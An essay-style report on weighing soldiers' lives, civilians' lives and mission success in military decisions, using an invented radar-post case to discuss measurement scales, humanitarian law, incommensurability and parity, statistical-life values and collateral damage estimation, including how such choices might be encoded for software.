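# Weighing human life against the mission: incommensurable values in military decisions and their machine-usable form

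## A commander's choice and the words used to judge it

Military commanders often have to choose between plans with different kinds of results. One plan may lead to the deaths of soldiers, another to the deaths of civilians, and a third may leave the mission unaccomplished. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when they have no common unit. The height of a wall and the depth of a ditch, by contrast, can both be measured in metres. Commanders have always made such choices without a common unit, and armed forces now want software to help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has a programme for this purpose called In the Moment. According to DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), the programme's researchers are trying to quantify how closely AI decision-makers match trusted humans in situations that have no right answer.

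In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung, break a commander's choice into four steps. The decision-maker lists the alternatives, works out the possible results of each, estimates how likely those results are, and decides how much each is worth. Their example is a fighter pilot hunting a missile battery, who can attack from a safer distance or go in close for a better chance of a hit. They argue that to finish the fourth step, the pilot has to put the benefit to the mission and the possible loss of life into "a single common metric". This report examines whether anyone can do that, and what to do if nobody can.

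### The radar post

The following invented case isolates the fourth step. A force must disable a radar post that directs rocket fire at a town. Its commander must choose among four plans, which the military calls courses of action.

| Course of action | Radar post | Soldiers expected dead | Civilians expected dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ground assault | destroyed | 6 | 1 |
| B: air strike | destroyed | 0 | 8 |
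| C: hold back | stays in action | 0 | 0 |
| D: same strike, larger bomb | destroyed | 0 | 12 |

The figures are forecasts that a real staff would argue about, but the example takes them as given so that any remaining disagreement is about value. Under Course C, nobody dies in the operation, but the post goes on directing rockets at the town, and the table has no column for the people they may kill. Holding back is therefore a moral choice like the others. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO define a moral decision as one that affects human values, and they include decisions not to act.

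Real soldiers face similar choices. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a US colonel's account from Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters shot at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. The soldiers could destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. These options correspond roughly to B, A and C. The soldiers also did not know whether any civilians were inside, which made the choice harder.

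One comparison in the table is easy. D destroys the same post as B and spares the same soldiers, but kills four more civilians. Anyone who agrees that twelve civilian deaths are worse than eight can see that D is worse, without having to weigh civilian lives against the radar post. The other comparisons are harder. Choosing B over A saves six soldiers but kills seven more civilians, and choosing B over C destroys the post but kills eight more civilians.

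### Ordinal and ratio measurement

Putting a number on something does not settle how the number may be used. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) described measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and showed that different rules produce different kinds of scale. Two of his four kinds matter most here.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, the standard example, ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). The step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 8 to 9, and any other set of rising numbers would carry the same information. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so an object that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Counting is the most familiar ratio scale. The Celsius scale falls between the two because its steps are equal but its zero is arbitrary.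 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30.

Stevens warned that averaging ordinal numbers introduces error to the extent that the steps between them are unequal, though he admitted that it often gives useful results. Military planners run the same risk when they add ranks. Marine Corps University's training page *COA Comparison and Decision* teaches officers to rank the courses of action on each criterion, add up the ranks and favour the lowest total. Suppose the commander at the radar post does this with three criteria (the post, soldiers' lives, civilians' lives) and lets tied courses share the better rank. The totals are 7 for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 6 for D, so the commander would favour B.

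B would have won by the same margin if it killed two civilians, or eleven, because its rank would not change. Worse, B's lead over C depends on including D. If the commander removes D, as anyone would, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for B and 5 for C. Marine Corps University recommends the method as a guard against perceptual bias, and it may be one. But anyone who adds the ranks also accepts, probably without noticing, that going from no civilian deaths to one matters as much as going from one to eight.

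### Outcomes that resist measurement

A non-metric outcome is a result that matters to the decision but has no agreed unit of worth. Outcomes lack such a unit for different reasons, and a solution that addresses one reason may not address another.

Some outcomes can only be ranked. The table treats the fate of the post as yes-or-no, but a real attack might wreck only the antenna, which the crew could replace within a week. An officer can rank the possible results as untouched, damaged and permanently lost. Scoring them 0, 1 and 2 preserves that order, but so does 0, 1 and 10. A damaged post counts as half a success on the first scoring and a tenth on the second, and nothing about the post shows which is correct. The officer could instead count days of radar silence, which would give a true ratio scale. Whether ten days are worth twice as much as five would still depend on how the force used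 them.

Other outcomes, such as "success", lack an agreed definition, so people who try to measure them may measure different things. DeWees and colleagues write of "success (however defined)". At the radar post, success could mean destroying the radar, stopping the rockets, or leaving the district safer a year later. The air strike destroys the radar, but it could fail to make the district safer if the eight deaths turn the local people against the force.

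Dignity and trust are harder still. The philosopher von Kriegstein (2022), in *A Primer on Moral Concepts and Vocabulary*, observes that values are "often quite indeterminate" and gives family as an example. One person may take valuing family to mean calling their parents, while another takes it to mean putting relatives ahead of strangers. A force could ask the townspeople to rate their trust in it from 1 to 7, but there is no reason to assume that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Whoever wrote the question would also have already chosen one meaning of trust over the others.

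Lives are a different case because they can be counted, but their worth has no unit. Twelve deaths are one and a half times as many as eight, but counting does not establish whether they are one and a half times as bad, whether a soldier's death weighs as much as a civilian's, or how many deaths the radar post would justify. Judging the ground assault better because it leaves seven dead and the air strike eight assumes that a soldier and a civilian count equally, which is one of the points in dispute.

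In 2000, a committee working for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It found the rule against excessive civilian harm easy to state but hard to apply, because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian injury against military advantage in the same way.

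The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. For Euclid, two lines have a common measure when both are whole multiples of some third line. The side and diagonal of a square have no common measure, but the diagonal is still longer. Lines can therefore be compared even when they lack a common unit, though philosophers disagree about how far this is true of values.

### Four rules of war

Officers usually defend a choice like this one in the terms of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers the rules of distinction, precautions and proportionality. A separate ICRC entry, *Military necessity*, covers the remaining rule.

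- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- Necessity: use only measures that a legitimate military purpose actually requires and that the law does not otherwise prohibit.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

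Courses A, B and D all target a post that directs rocket fire, which makes it a military objective, so the principle of distinction rules out none of them. The duty to take precautions counts against D, because the smaller bomb would achieve the same result. It may also count against B, because a ground assault would kill seven fewer civilians. That depends on whether an assault that would lose six soldiers is "feasible", and the ICRC concedes that the meaning of this word in practice remains controversial. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières' guide to humanitarian law notes that the law contains no objective standard for "excessive".

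### Right, wrong and permissible

A lawful attack can still be wrong, so judging it requires ethical terms as well as legal ones. Von Kriegstein begins by separating descriptive claims about how things are, such as "The strike will probably kill eight civilians," from normative claims that evaluate them, such as "The strike is wrong."

When there are only two options, "right" and "wrong" are enough, because the better option is right and the other is wrong. With more options, these two words are not enough. Von Kriegstein imagines someone who wins $400 at a charity auction and could return it to the charity, give it to a different one, or buy a present for their mother. None of these is wrong, but they cannot all be right if "right" means that the winner should do it, because the winner cannot do all three with the same money. Philosophers therefore speak of actions as obligatory, permissible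 or impermissible. Logicians who formalise these ideas add two more statuses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists as omissible (one may leave it undone) and optional (one may do it or not).

A course of action is wrong if the commander must not take it and permissible if the commander may take it. It is right, in the strict sense, if the commander must take it because every alternative is wrong. There may therefore be no right course at the radar post. A and B could both be permissible, and then the commander may choose either. All four could also be wrong, which philosophers call a moral dilemma.

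Killing eight civilians is ordinarily wrong, so anyone who defends the air strike must justify it. Von Kriegstein uses "justification" to mean a feature of the situation that makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible, as self-defence can do for a punch. An excuse only frees the person from responsibility, and the act stays wrong. The number of deaths alone cannot show that a strike is justified. Von Kriegstein compares an air force that bombs a village to demoralise the population, killing 50 civilians, with one that bombs a munitions factory whose explosion kills 50 civilians nearby. People generally condemn the first attack and often accept the second, even if the general who ordered it knew that the civilians would die.

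The argument for course B must go roughly like this. First, the strike will destroy the post and kill about eight civilians but no soldiers. Second, destroying this post matters enough to permit eight civilian deaths when the other way of destroying it would kill six soldiers and one civilian. Third, the strike is therefore permissible. The first step is a forecast, the third is a verdict, and only the second connects them. A critic can accept every figure in the table, reject the second step, and conclude that the strike is wrong. A briefing that gives the commander only the figures therefore doesn't justify the strike.

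### What a machine would need

A machine-usable form is a representation that a program can use to compare courses of action, exclude some of them, or flag them for a person to decide. The connecting claim, which an experienced officer may leave unspoken, must be written out for a program.

DeWees and colleagues would express the commander's values as numbers. They imagine a commander who gives 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and subtracts 500 for each fighter jet lost. That commander should be indifferent between sinking one carrier with no losses and sinking two with the loss of two fighters, since both total 1,000 points. If one outcome seems clearly better, the points are wrong and the commander should change them. By the same method, A beats B at the radar post only if a civilian's life is worth more than six-sevenths of a soldier's, and B beats C only if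 silencing the post is worth more than eight civilian lives. DeWees and colleagues would let machines handle the alternatives, the results and the probabilities, but would leave the point values to human judgment.

An exchange rate between lives and radar posts is one of several ways to represent this choice in a program. In a teaching card, the Centre for Military Ethics tells officers to discard any option that crosses a legal or moral "red line", with no further assessment. A program can follow that instruction without an exchange rate, and it can also drop D because B is better on one count and worse on none. Whatever form its designers choose, they have to define "success" before the program compares anything and keep it from averaging grades as though they were lengths. They also have to make the program hand the choice back to the commander when the principles they wrote down are not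 enough to choose between A and B.

Who makes the decision then depends on how much the instruction leaves open. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that people should make every moral decision, while machines may carry out decisions that people have made beforehand. They see no sharp line between the two. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision, but an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to making one. If the commander's program is told to reject any strike that it predicts will kill more than ten civilians, it will pass B and reject D, and the person who wrote "ten" made that decision. If it is told to reject any strike that would cause excessive civilian harm, the program has to work out for itself what "excessive" means.

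## What it means for values to be incommensurable

People who say that a life cannot be weighed against a mission may mean that the two have no common unit, that no military gain makes up for a lost life, or that the two cannot be compared at all. On the third view, a plan that trades one for the other is neither better nor worse than its alternatives. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes these claims in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013). A commander can accept the first two and still have good reason to prefer one plan to another.

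### No unit, no compensation, no comparison

Chang suggests that Aristotle may have been the first to hold that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. Aristotle denied that money measures the worth of everything, but hinted that it might do well enough for practical purposes. On this view, a government cannot strictly measure the lives that new safety equipment would save against the equipment's price, but it may still settle on a figure so that it can make a decision.

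A gain can outweigh a loss without compensating for it. Someone who takes a thrilling job in a distant city may gain more than they lose, but the job does not replace the friends they leave behind. Many people likewise hold that no economic gain makes up for a death. The philosopher John Rawls made the related point that a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a hardship. At the radar post, the air strike spares six soldiers who would be lost in the ground assault, but that does nothing for the seven additional civilians the strike kills. The strike could still be the better or the worse choice, because the lack of compensation means only that something is lost either way, not which loss is worse.

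Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other evaluative relation holds between them. Saying that two options are incomparable is a much stronger claim than saying that they lack a common unit, and the second does not imply the first. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays points out that one option can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units". Suppose an officer proposed a fifth plan for the radar post, a bombardment that would kill 200 civilians but none of the officer's own soldiers. Almost anyone would rank the ground assault above it, including people who have no idea how many civilian lives equal a soldier's. Even an officer who counted a civilian as a twentieth of a soldier would have to rank the assault higher.

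Philosophers define "incommensurable" differently. Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) traces the contemporary debate to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang reserves the word for the lack of a common unit, which is closer to its origin in geometry. The word has Chang's sense here.

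Every comparison is made in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. The air strike is better than the ground assault for protecting the force and worse for protecting civilians, and nobody disputes either judgment. It is harder to say which plan is better when everything relevant counts. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang allows that "all things considered" may stand for nothing more than a list of the things considered. Asking which plan is better overall therefore does not assume that protecting the force and protecting civilians can be measured in the same unit.

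### Extreme cases

One argument for incomparability is that some values are too different in kind to compare, as a life and a military gain may seem to be. Chang answers with extreme cases. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and one might blame the difference between music and the visual arts. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter, even though they also worked in different arts. So the difference between the arts cannot be what makes Mozart and Michelangelo hard to compare.

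The same test applies to lives and military gains. Suppose the air strike would kill eight civilians and destroy only a flag on the roof of the radar post. No decent person would think the flag was worth eight lives. Now suppose a strike would end the rocket fire for good and break a few windows in the nearest street. Hardly anyone would hesitate. Both cases weigh harm to civilians against a military gain, and both are easy to decide, so these values are comparable in principle. Some cases between these extremes may still be incomparable, but anyone who says this of A and B needs a better reason than that a life and a mission are different kinds of thing.

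Some people will answer that life is priceless and that even the comparison is wrong. Raz built an argument on reactions like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people typically feel indignant when offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship. By the same reasoning, an officer willing to put a price on a soldier's life might be unfit to lead soldiers.

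Chang thinks such reactions are evidence that the values can be compared. If friendship and money were incomparable, neither would be better than the other, yet people who feel insulted by the offer think friendship is worth more. Someone who holds that no military gain could ever justify a civilian's death has also ranked lives above military gain. The philosopher James Griffin calls this trumping: any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of the other. Few people live by such a ranking. Chang imagines an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but, without misjudging the value of life, works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals.

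### The small-improvement argument

The extreme cases are easy, but the choice between A and B is hard. Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They do not seem exactly equal either, because then a slightly better version of the legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a hint of it in the study of preferences to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, and a full version to Duncan Luce in 1958.

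Applying the argument to the radar post requires another plan, A-plus, which is the same ground assault with better smoke cover. The better cover reduces soldier deaths from six to five, and one civilian still dies.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A-plus is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.
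5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equal to B.

Premise 2 is the safest, because one fewer person dies under A-plus than under A, and nothing else changes. Premise 1 depends on who is judging. Someone who counts all lives equally will say that A is better, because seven people die instead of eight, and someone who puts the force first will say that B is better. The argument applies only to people who have heard both sides and are still unwilling to call either plan better.

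Under Premise 3, one soldier's life also does not settle the choice for them. A "small" improvement here means only one too small to decide between A and B, though the word sounds callous when applied to a life. Anyone for whom the sixth soldier does decide it can substitute a lesser change, such as one fewer broken leg.

If the premises hold, they are a problem for the point system that DeWees and colleagues propose. Under a fixed exchange rate, A and B tie only if a civilian's life is worth exactly six-sevenths of a soldier's, and at that rate A-plus beats B. A commander who can rank neither A nor A-plus against B therefore has no fixed rate to report.

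### Five explanations

Philosophers disagree about what is going on in such cases. Their main explanations come to the following.

| Explanation | What is true of A and B |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they tie, but nobody knows which |
| Vagueness | There is no definite fact about which is better |
| Incomparability | No evaluative relation holds between them |
| Parity | They are comparable, by a fourth relation |
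| Permissible preferences | A reasonable person may prefer either |

Donald Regan defends the explanation from ignorance. According to Chang, Regan thinks that one of the three ordinary relations always holds, and that nobody is justified in asserting premise 1 because very different options are hard to compare and the most anyone can say is that they are unsure. At the radar post, the table gives the casualty figures, so the ignorance would have to be about value itself.

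Chang replies with a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better, and who would still find neither better if the tea were slightly more fragrant. Nobody is better placed than that person to judge which drink tastes better to them. The example helps a commander little, because commanders have no such authority over whether six soldiers outweigh seven civilians. In a closer example from Chang, the members of an appointments committee read everything that two philosophers have written, consult experts, argue at length and conclude that neither candidate is more talented. They have positive grounds for that conclusion and do not merely lack evidence. A military staff that had argued as carefully about A and B could say the same. Regan can insist that they are all mistaken, but then has to explain why careful people keep making this mistake. If Regan is right, a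 commander who hesitates should think harder or take better advice. On the other explanations, further thought may never produce a ranking.

Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Adapted to the radar post, it keeps the air strike the same and varies the number of soldiers lost in the assault. If none are lost, the assault is clearly better, and if several hundred are lost, nearly everyone would call it worse. Suppose that at every number in between, the assault is better, worse or exactly equal. Then at some point a difference of one or two soldiers must change it from better to worse. Anyone who finds that incredible has to accept that, over some range of numbers, the assault is none of the three.

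This reasoning resembles a puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Most philosophers attribute the puzzle to the vagueness of the word "heap", and John Broome explains hard choices in a similar way. His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at one end are definitely redder than the orange, colours at the other end are definitely not, and those in the middle are borderline. "Better" could be vague in the same way. An assault that lost no soldiers would be definitely better than the strike, one that lost several hundred would be definitely worse, and one that lost six would be borderline.

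Broome once supported this view with the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if it is definitely false that B is better than A, but not definitely false that A is better than B, then A is definitely better than B. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He would rather take a holiday in any large country than in any country that is not large, and is otherwise indifferent to size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely large when we compare it with Ireland, but definitely not large when we compare it with China.

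Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle is not true in every case, but keeps the vagueness view on other grounds. As the assault's losses fall, it seems to compare steadily better with the strike. Vagueness explains this, because the assault becomes better than the strike on more of the ways of making "better" precise. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, also defends the view without the principle.

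Chang's main objection is that people may settle the borderline cases of a vague word arbitrarily, but not the question of which option is better. If a clerk has to sort men into "bald" and "not bald", the clerk may toss a coin over a borderline man, and a second clerk who sorts him differently has no real disagreement with the first. But two officers who disagree about whether the assault is better than the strike do have a real disagreement, and a coin toss would not resolve it. Similarly, a staff can stipulate whether a radar post with a wrecked antenna counts as "destroyed", but not that B is better than A. Chang concedes that the objection works only against vagueness as philosophers have understood it so far. A defender could reply that "better" is a special sort of vague word, whose borderline cases call for argument.

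Raz's explanation is that A and B are incomparable. In his view, we use reason to rule out the bad options and identify the eligible ones, then choose among those by an act of will. Chang objects that a justified choice depends on some comparison between the options, so if A and B were incomparable, nothing could justify choosing one over the other. She proposes instead that options can be on a par, which means that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

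The argument for parity starts from an extreme version of the ground assault, one that loses several hundred soldiers. This version is plainly worse than the air strike, so the two are comparable. Reducing the deaths one at a time leads back to the original assault. Chang finds it hard to believe that a small change in one respect could make two comparable options incomparable. If no single step does so, the original assault is also comparable with the air strike. Since it is neither better nor worse than the air strike, nor equal to it, the two must stand in a fourth relation, parity.

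This argument has two weak points. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it depends on the vagueness of "comparable" and is therefore another puzzle about heaps. Chang admits that it fails wherever a rule, rather than a balancing of values, determines which options are comparable. The rule that eliminates course D is of this kind, since it ranks one plan above another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Under that rule, an assault that kills one soldier and one civilian is not comparable with a strike that kills eight civilians. If the assault kills the civilian but no soldiers, it is better than the strike, so one soldier's death determines whether the plans are comparable. The case for parity at the radar post therefore assumes that people can balance soldiers' lives against civilians', which someone who calls the plans incomparable may deny.

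Wlodek Rabinowicz defines the fourth relation in terms of preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, one option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. One officer might count a civilian's life as equal to a soldier's and so prefer A to B, while a colleague counts it as half a soldier's and prefers B. If both attitudes are reasonable, A and B are on a par. Both officers prefer A-plus to A, so A-plus is better than A. But the colleague still prefers B to A-plus, so A-plus is not better than B. This produces the pattern in the small-improvement argument even though each officer has a complete ranking.

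This account fits the radar post best because it explains why competent officers disagree without assuming that one of them has made an error. It also shifts the dispute to which preferences are reasonable, since somebody has to settle that before a range of weights can yield a verdict. The edge of that range may be vague. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how to add vagueness to a model of this kind, and doubts Broome's view that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability.

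The differences between these explanations affect what a program can represent. A programmer might give each plan a range of scores instead of a single score, and treat plans with overlapping ranges as on a par. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, with a mathematical proof, that no such scheme can represent parity.

The scheme breaks down in the radar post case. Let B-plus be the air strike with seven civilian deaths instead of eight, and suppose that neither version of the strike is better or worse than either version of the assault. A-plus's range must lie wholly above A's, and B-plus's wholly above B's. The ranges for B and A-plus must overlap, since neither option is better, so B's range reaches higher than anything in A's. B-plus's range is higher still, so the program will rank B-plus above A, which contradicts the supposition.

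### Whether every choice reveals a price

Someone might object that commanders do choose, and that every choice reveals an exchange rate. A commander who orders the air strike accepts seven more civilian deaths to save six soldiers. On this argument, the commander must value a civilian's life at no more than six-sevenths of a soldier's, whatever the commander says.

A single choice only sets a limit on the rate, however, and further choices may not narrow it down. Suppose the commander chooses B over A-plus on Monday. On Friday, at a similar post, the smoke has run out and the commander chooses A over B. Monday's choice implies that a civilian's life is worth at most five-sevenths of a soldier's, and Friday's implies that it is worth at least six-sevenths, so no rate fits both. If neither plan was better on either day, each choice was permissible when the commander made it and there was no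 rate for the choices to reveal, though an economist might call the commander inconsistent.

Chang gives another reason to doubt that a decision shows the options were comparable. The judge of a piano competition cannot rank Anastice and Beatrice for musical talent but has to award the prize to one of them. The judge might award it for effort, or to please the event's sponsor, who is Anastice's uncle. That decision does not show that the two were comparable in talent, because the judge made it on other grounds. Similarly, a commander stuck between A and B might choose the strike because it can happen before dawn, or the assault because standing orders forbid bombing near housing, without judging what a life is worth.

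An exchange rate that an observer infers from past choices also differs from the prices and casualty thresholds that institutions set deliberately, because someone has adopted those and can answer for them. Still, past choices are evidence, and if a force regularly accepts dozens of civilian deaths to save one soldier, its critics are entitled to ask why, even if no one in the force ever had a rate in mind.

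### Being led step by step to a worse plan

A commander with gaps in their ranking can end up with a worse plan through a series of switches that each seem permissible, a danger that a complete ranking avoids. Suppose the staff has settled on A-plus. In the evening the air force offers B, which is not worse, and the commander switches. At midnight the army offers the assault again, but the smoke has gone to another unit, so the offer is now plan A. A is not worse than B, and the commander switches back. The commander has now exchanged A-plus for A, and one more soldier will die for nothing. Chang calls a person in this position a "merit pump", after the money pumps of economics, in which a trader with circular preferences pays for a series of exchanges and ends up where they began.

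Chang uses the example against philosophers who think that reason permits a choice between incomparable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the example is equally a problem for anyone who permits a free choice between options that are on a par.

One reply is that constant switching is itself a bad option. Someone who keeps changing careers gets little out of any of them. Repeatedly changing the plan for an attack is also harmful, because each new plan takes time to prepare and confuses the units involved. This reply works only when switching does significant harm, and two changes made on paper a week before the operation may do almost none.

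Broome replies, without relying on such costs, that choosing B over A-plus was also, by implication, choosing B over anything worse than A-plus, including A. The commander may go back to the assault, but only by repudiating the earlier decision. According to Broome, people who change their minds in this way need not be irrational, even if they end up worse off than they could have been. Only endorsing both decisions at the same time would be puzzling.

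Chang replies that when the reasons a situation gives do not settle the matter, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason to stay with it.

Broome's reply suggests a rule that a headquarters could follow. It would not accept a plan worse than one it had already rejected, unless it was prepared to reopen the earlier decision. To apply the rule, the headquarters needs a list of rejected plans but no exchange rate. A program that keeps no such list, and compares only the two plans it is given, would have no protection against the midnight switch. Oddly, the rule lets a commander who never saw A-plus choose A over B but forbids this to one who rejected A-plus, although both now face the same two plans. The rule should lapse when the facts change, so the evening's decision in favour of the strike would no longer bind anyone if new intelligence showed a school beside the radar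 post.

### Regret after a right choice

Commanders who have chosen rightly may still have reason to regret the losses their choice caused. Chang cites the classic discussion of the subject, Bernard Williams's essay "Ethical Consistency", first published in 1965. Williams compared conflicts between moral demands with conflicts between beliefs. A person who discovers that two of their beliefs conflict gives up the one that turns out to be false, and has nothing left to regret. But when two moral demands conflict, the weaker one does not vanish because the stronger one prevailed. A commander who orders the ground assault had a strong reason not to send six soldiers to their deaths, and philosophers call what is left of that reason the moral remainder.

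A choice leaves a remainder, something to regret, when the gain does not compensate for the loss. If the seven civilians whom the assault spares made up for the six soldiers in every way, there would be nothing to regret, just as nobody regrets exchanging one ten-pound note for two. Because they do not, regret is reasonable even if the assault was clearly the better plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Griffin's argument that this regret does not prove the options were incomparable. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream may take two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. They have no doubt about which option is better, but the vanilla does not replace what they gave up.

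Regret can also follow a choice between things of the same kind. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. The two deaths may be equally bad, but she still has reason to grieve. An officer who can pull only one of two wounded soldiers out of a burning vehicle faces a similar choice, between losses that are equal and can be measured in the same unit.

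A commander who was right to order the assault has done no wrong, so this kind of regret is not an admission of guilt. The loss may still create duties, such as telling the families the truth, caring for the wounded, and looking for a way to take the next post with fewer casualties. If the staff subtracts the deaths from the value of the mission and reports only the difference, the report will omit those duties.

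## How militaries weigh soldiers' and civilians' lives

Armed forces already attach numbers to lives. Officials who buy equipment can compare its price with the deaths it should prevent, and a headquarters can set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a local commander needs permission to attack. Neither number gives the relative weight of soldiers' and civilians' lives, so neither is enough to decide between courses A and B. That choice depends on how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians, which philosophers, officers and lawyers disagree about.

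### What an army pays to save a life

Economists put a price on safety by studying how people trade money against small risks. Suppose 100,000 workers each take a job that pays $110 a year more than an otherwise identical one but raises their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. On average, one more of them will die each year, and together they receive $11 million a year in extra pay. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

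Governments use such figures to decide which safety measures are worth buying. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Pentagon has had no standard figure, so *The Military VSL* (Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi, 2024) proposed $11.8 million in 2021 dollars, based on 68 studies of wages and risk. At that value, the better smoke cover in plan A-plus, which spares one soldier, would be worth buying at any price up to $11.8 million.

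Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, applied this kind of test to two programmes that gave American troops better-protected vehicles. They had to call the vehicles Types 1, 2 and 3 as a condition of publication. Buying, shipping and running one for three years cost about $143,000 for the light Type 1, $345,000 for Type 2 and $780,000 for the heavily armoured Type 3.

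Rohlfs and Sullivan used monthly records from 424 units over 71 months to estimate how a unit's deaths changed as it exchanged one type of vehicle for another. A unit might lose fewer soldiers after receiving new vehicles only because the enemy had become less active, so they compared units in the same province and month. In their preferred calculations, they also compared each unit with itself over time.

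Replacing 100 Type 1 vehicles with Type 2 cost about $561,000 a month. Rohlfs and Sullivan valued a statistical life at $7.5 million, so the exchange had to prevent 0.075 deaths a month, or about one every 13 months, to be worth the money. For infantry units, the estimated cost per life saved ranged from $1.1 million to $24.6 million. The three calculations that compared each unit with itself gave $1.1 million, $1.8 million and $9.1 million, and Rohlfs and Sullivan concluded that the exchange was worth its cost for the infantry.

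Moving from Type 2 to Type 3 hardly reduced deaths, so it failed the test. But the Type 3 arrived during a calm period, when there were few deaths to prevent. By a rough calculation, it might have saved infantry lives in heavier fighting at a cost of $1.4 million to $4.1 million each.

A critic named Gayl said the analysis ignored what had killed the soldiers and how their deaths were related to the vehicles. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that they had measured a unit's total casualties, not its casualties per attack, and that their results were stable. Counting total casualties captures changes in behaviour that a crash test would miss. For instance, armoured and cavalry units used their heavier tracked vehicles less once they had the new ones, and lost more soldiers. Still, some estimates for the infantry are above $7.5 million and others are below it, so the conclusion depends on which calculation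 one trusts.

A cost per life saved is the amount a programme spent for each death it prevented. Neither this figure nor the value of a statistical life measures the worth of a particular soldier. Each of the 100,000 workers accepted a tiny risk for $110, which doesn't mean that any of them would have agreed to die for $11 million. Most people would refuse any sum to accept certain death. Economists generally find that the value of a statistical life holds only for risks below about 1 in 1,000. If 120 soldiers carry out the ground assault and six die, each faces a risk of 1 in 20, far above that limit.

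The figure also depends on how much money people have. Economists who scaled the $11.8 million to military pay got $3.2 million for the lowest-paid private and $27.6 million for a brigadier general, though they recommended a single figure for nearly all purposes. Greenberg, Greenstone, Ryan and Yankovich (2021) inferred a value of only $500,000 to $900,000 from the choices of about 430,000 American soldiers who were offered reenlistment bonuses. The soldiers may have reenlisted out of patriotism or loyalty to their unit, in which case the low figure is weak evidence of how much they valued their lives.

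Using these prices to choose between A and B could favor the option that kills more people because those people are poor. Suppose that people near the radar post earn a tenth of what Americans earn and that the value of a statistical life falls in proportion. The seven additional civilians whom the air strike kills would then count for about $8 million and the six soldiers it spares for about $71 million, so the strike would win by a wide margin. A price that reflects what people can afford to pay for safety may help an army choose vehicles, but it doesn't measure whose life matters more.

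### Estimating civilian casualties

For air strikes and artillery, the US military has relied on counts of people instead of prices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a classified version has since replaced, sets out five levels of analysis. Analysts first draw a hazard area around the target. If it contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, they record a low estimate and stop. Otherwise they move to the next level and consider a different weapon, a delayed fuze that makes the bomb explode underground, or another change that would shrink the hazard area. They calculate casualties only at the fifth level, if the earlier levels have not produced a low estimate or the target is an especially sensitive type.

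For each building or outdoor area at risk, the formula is:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

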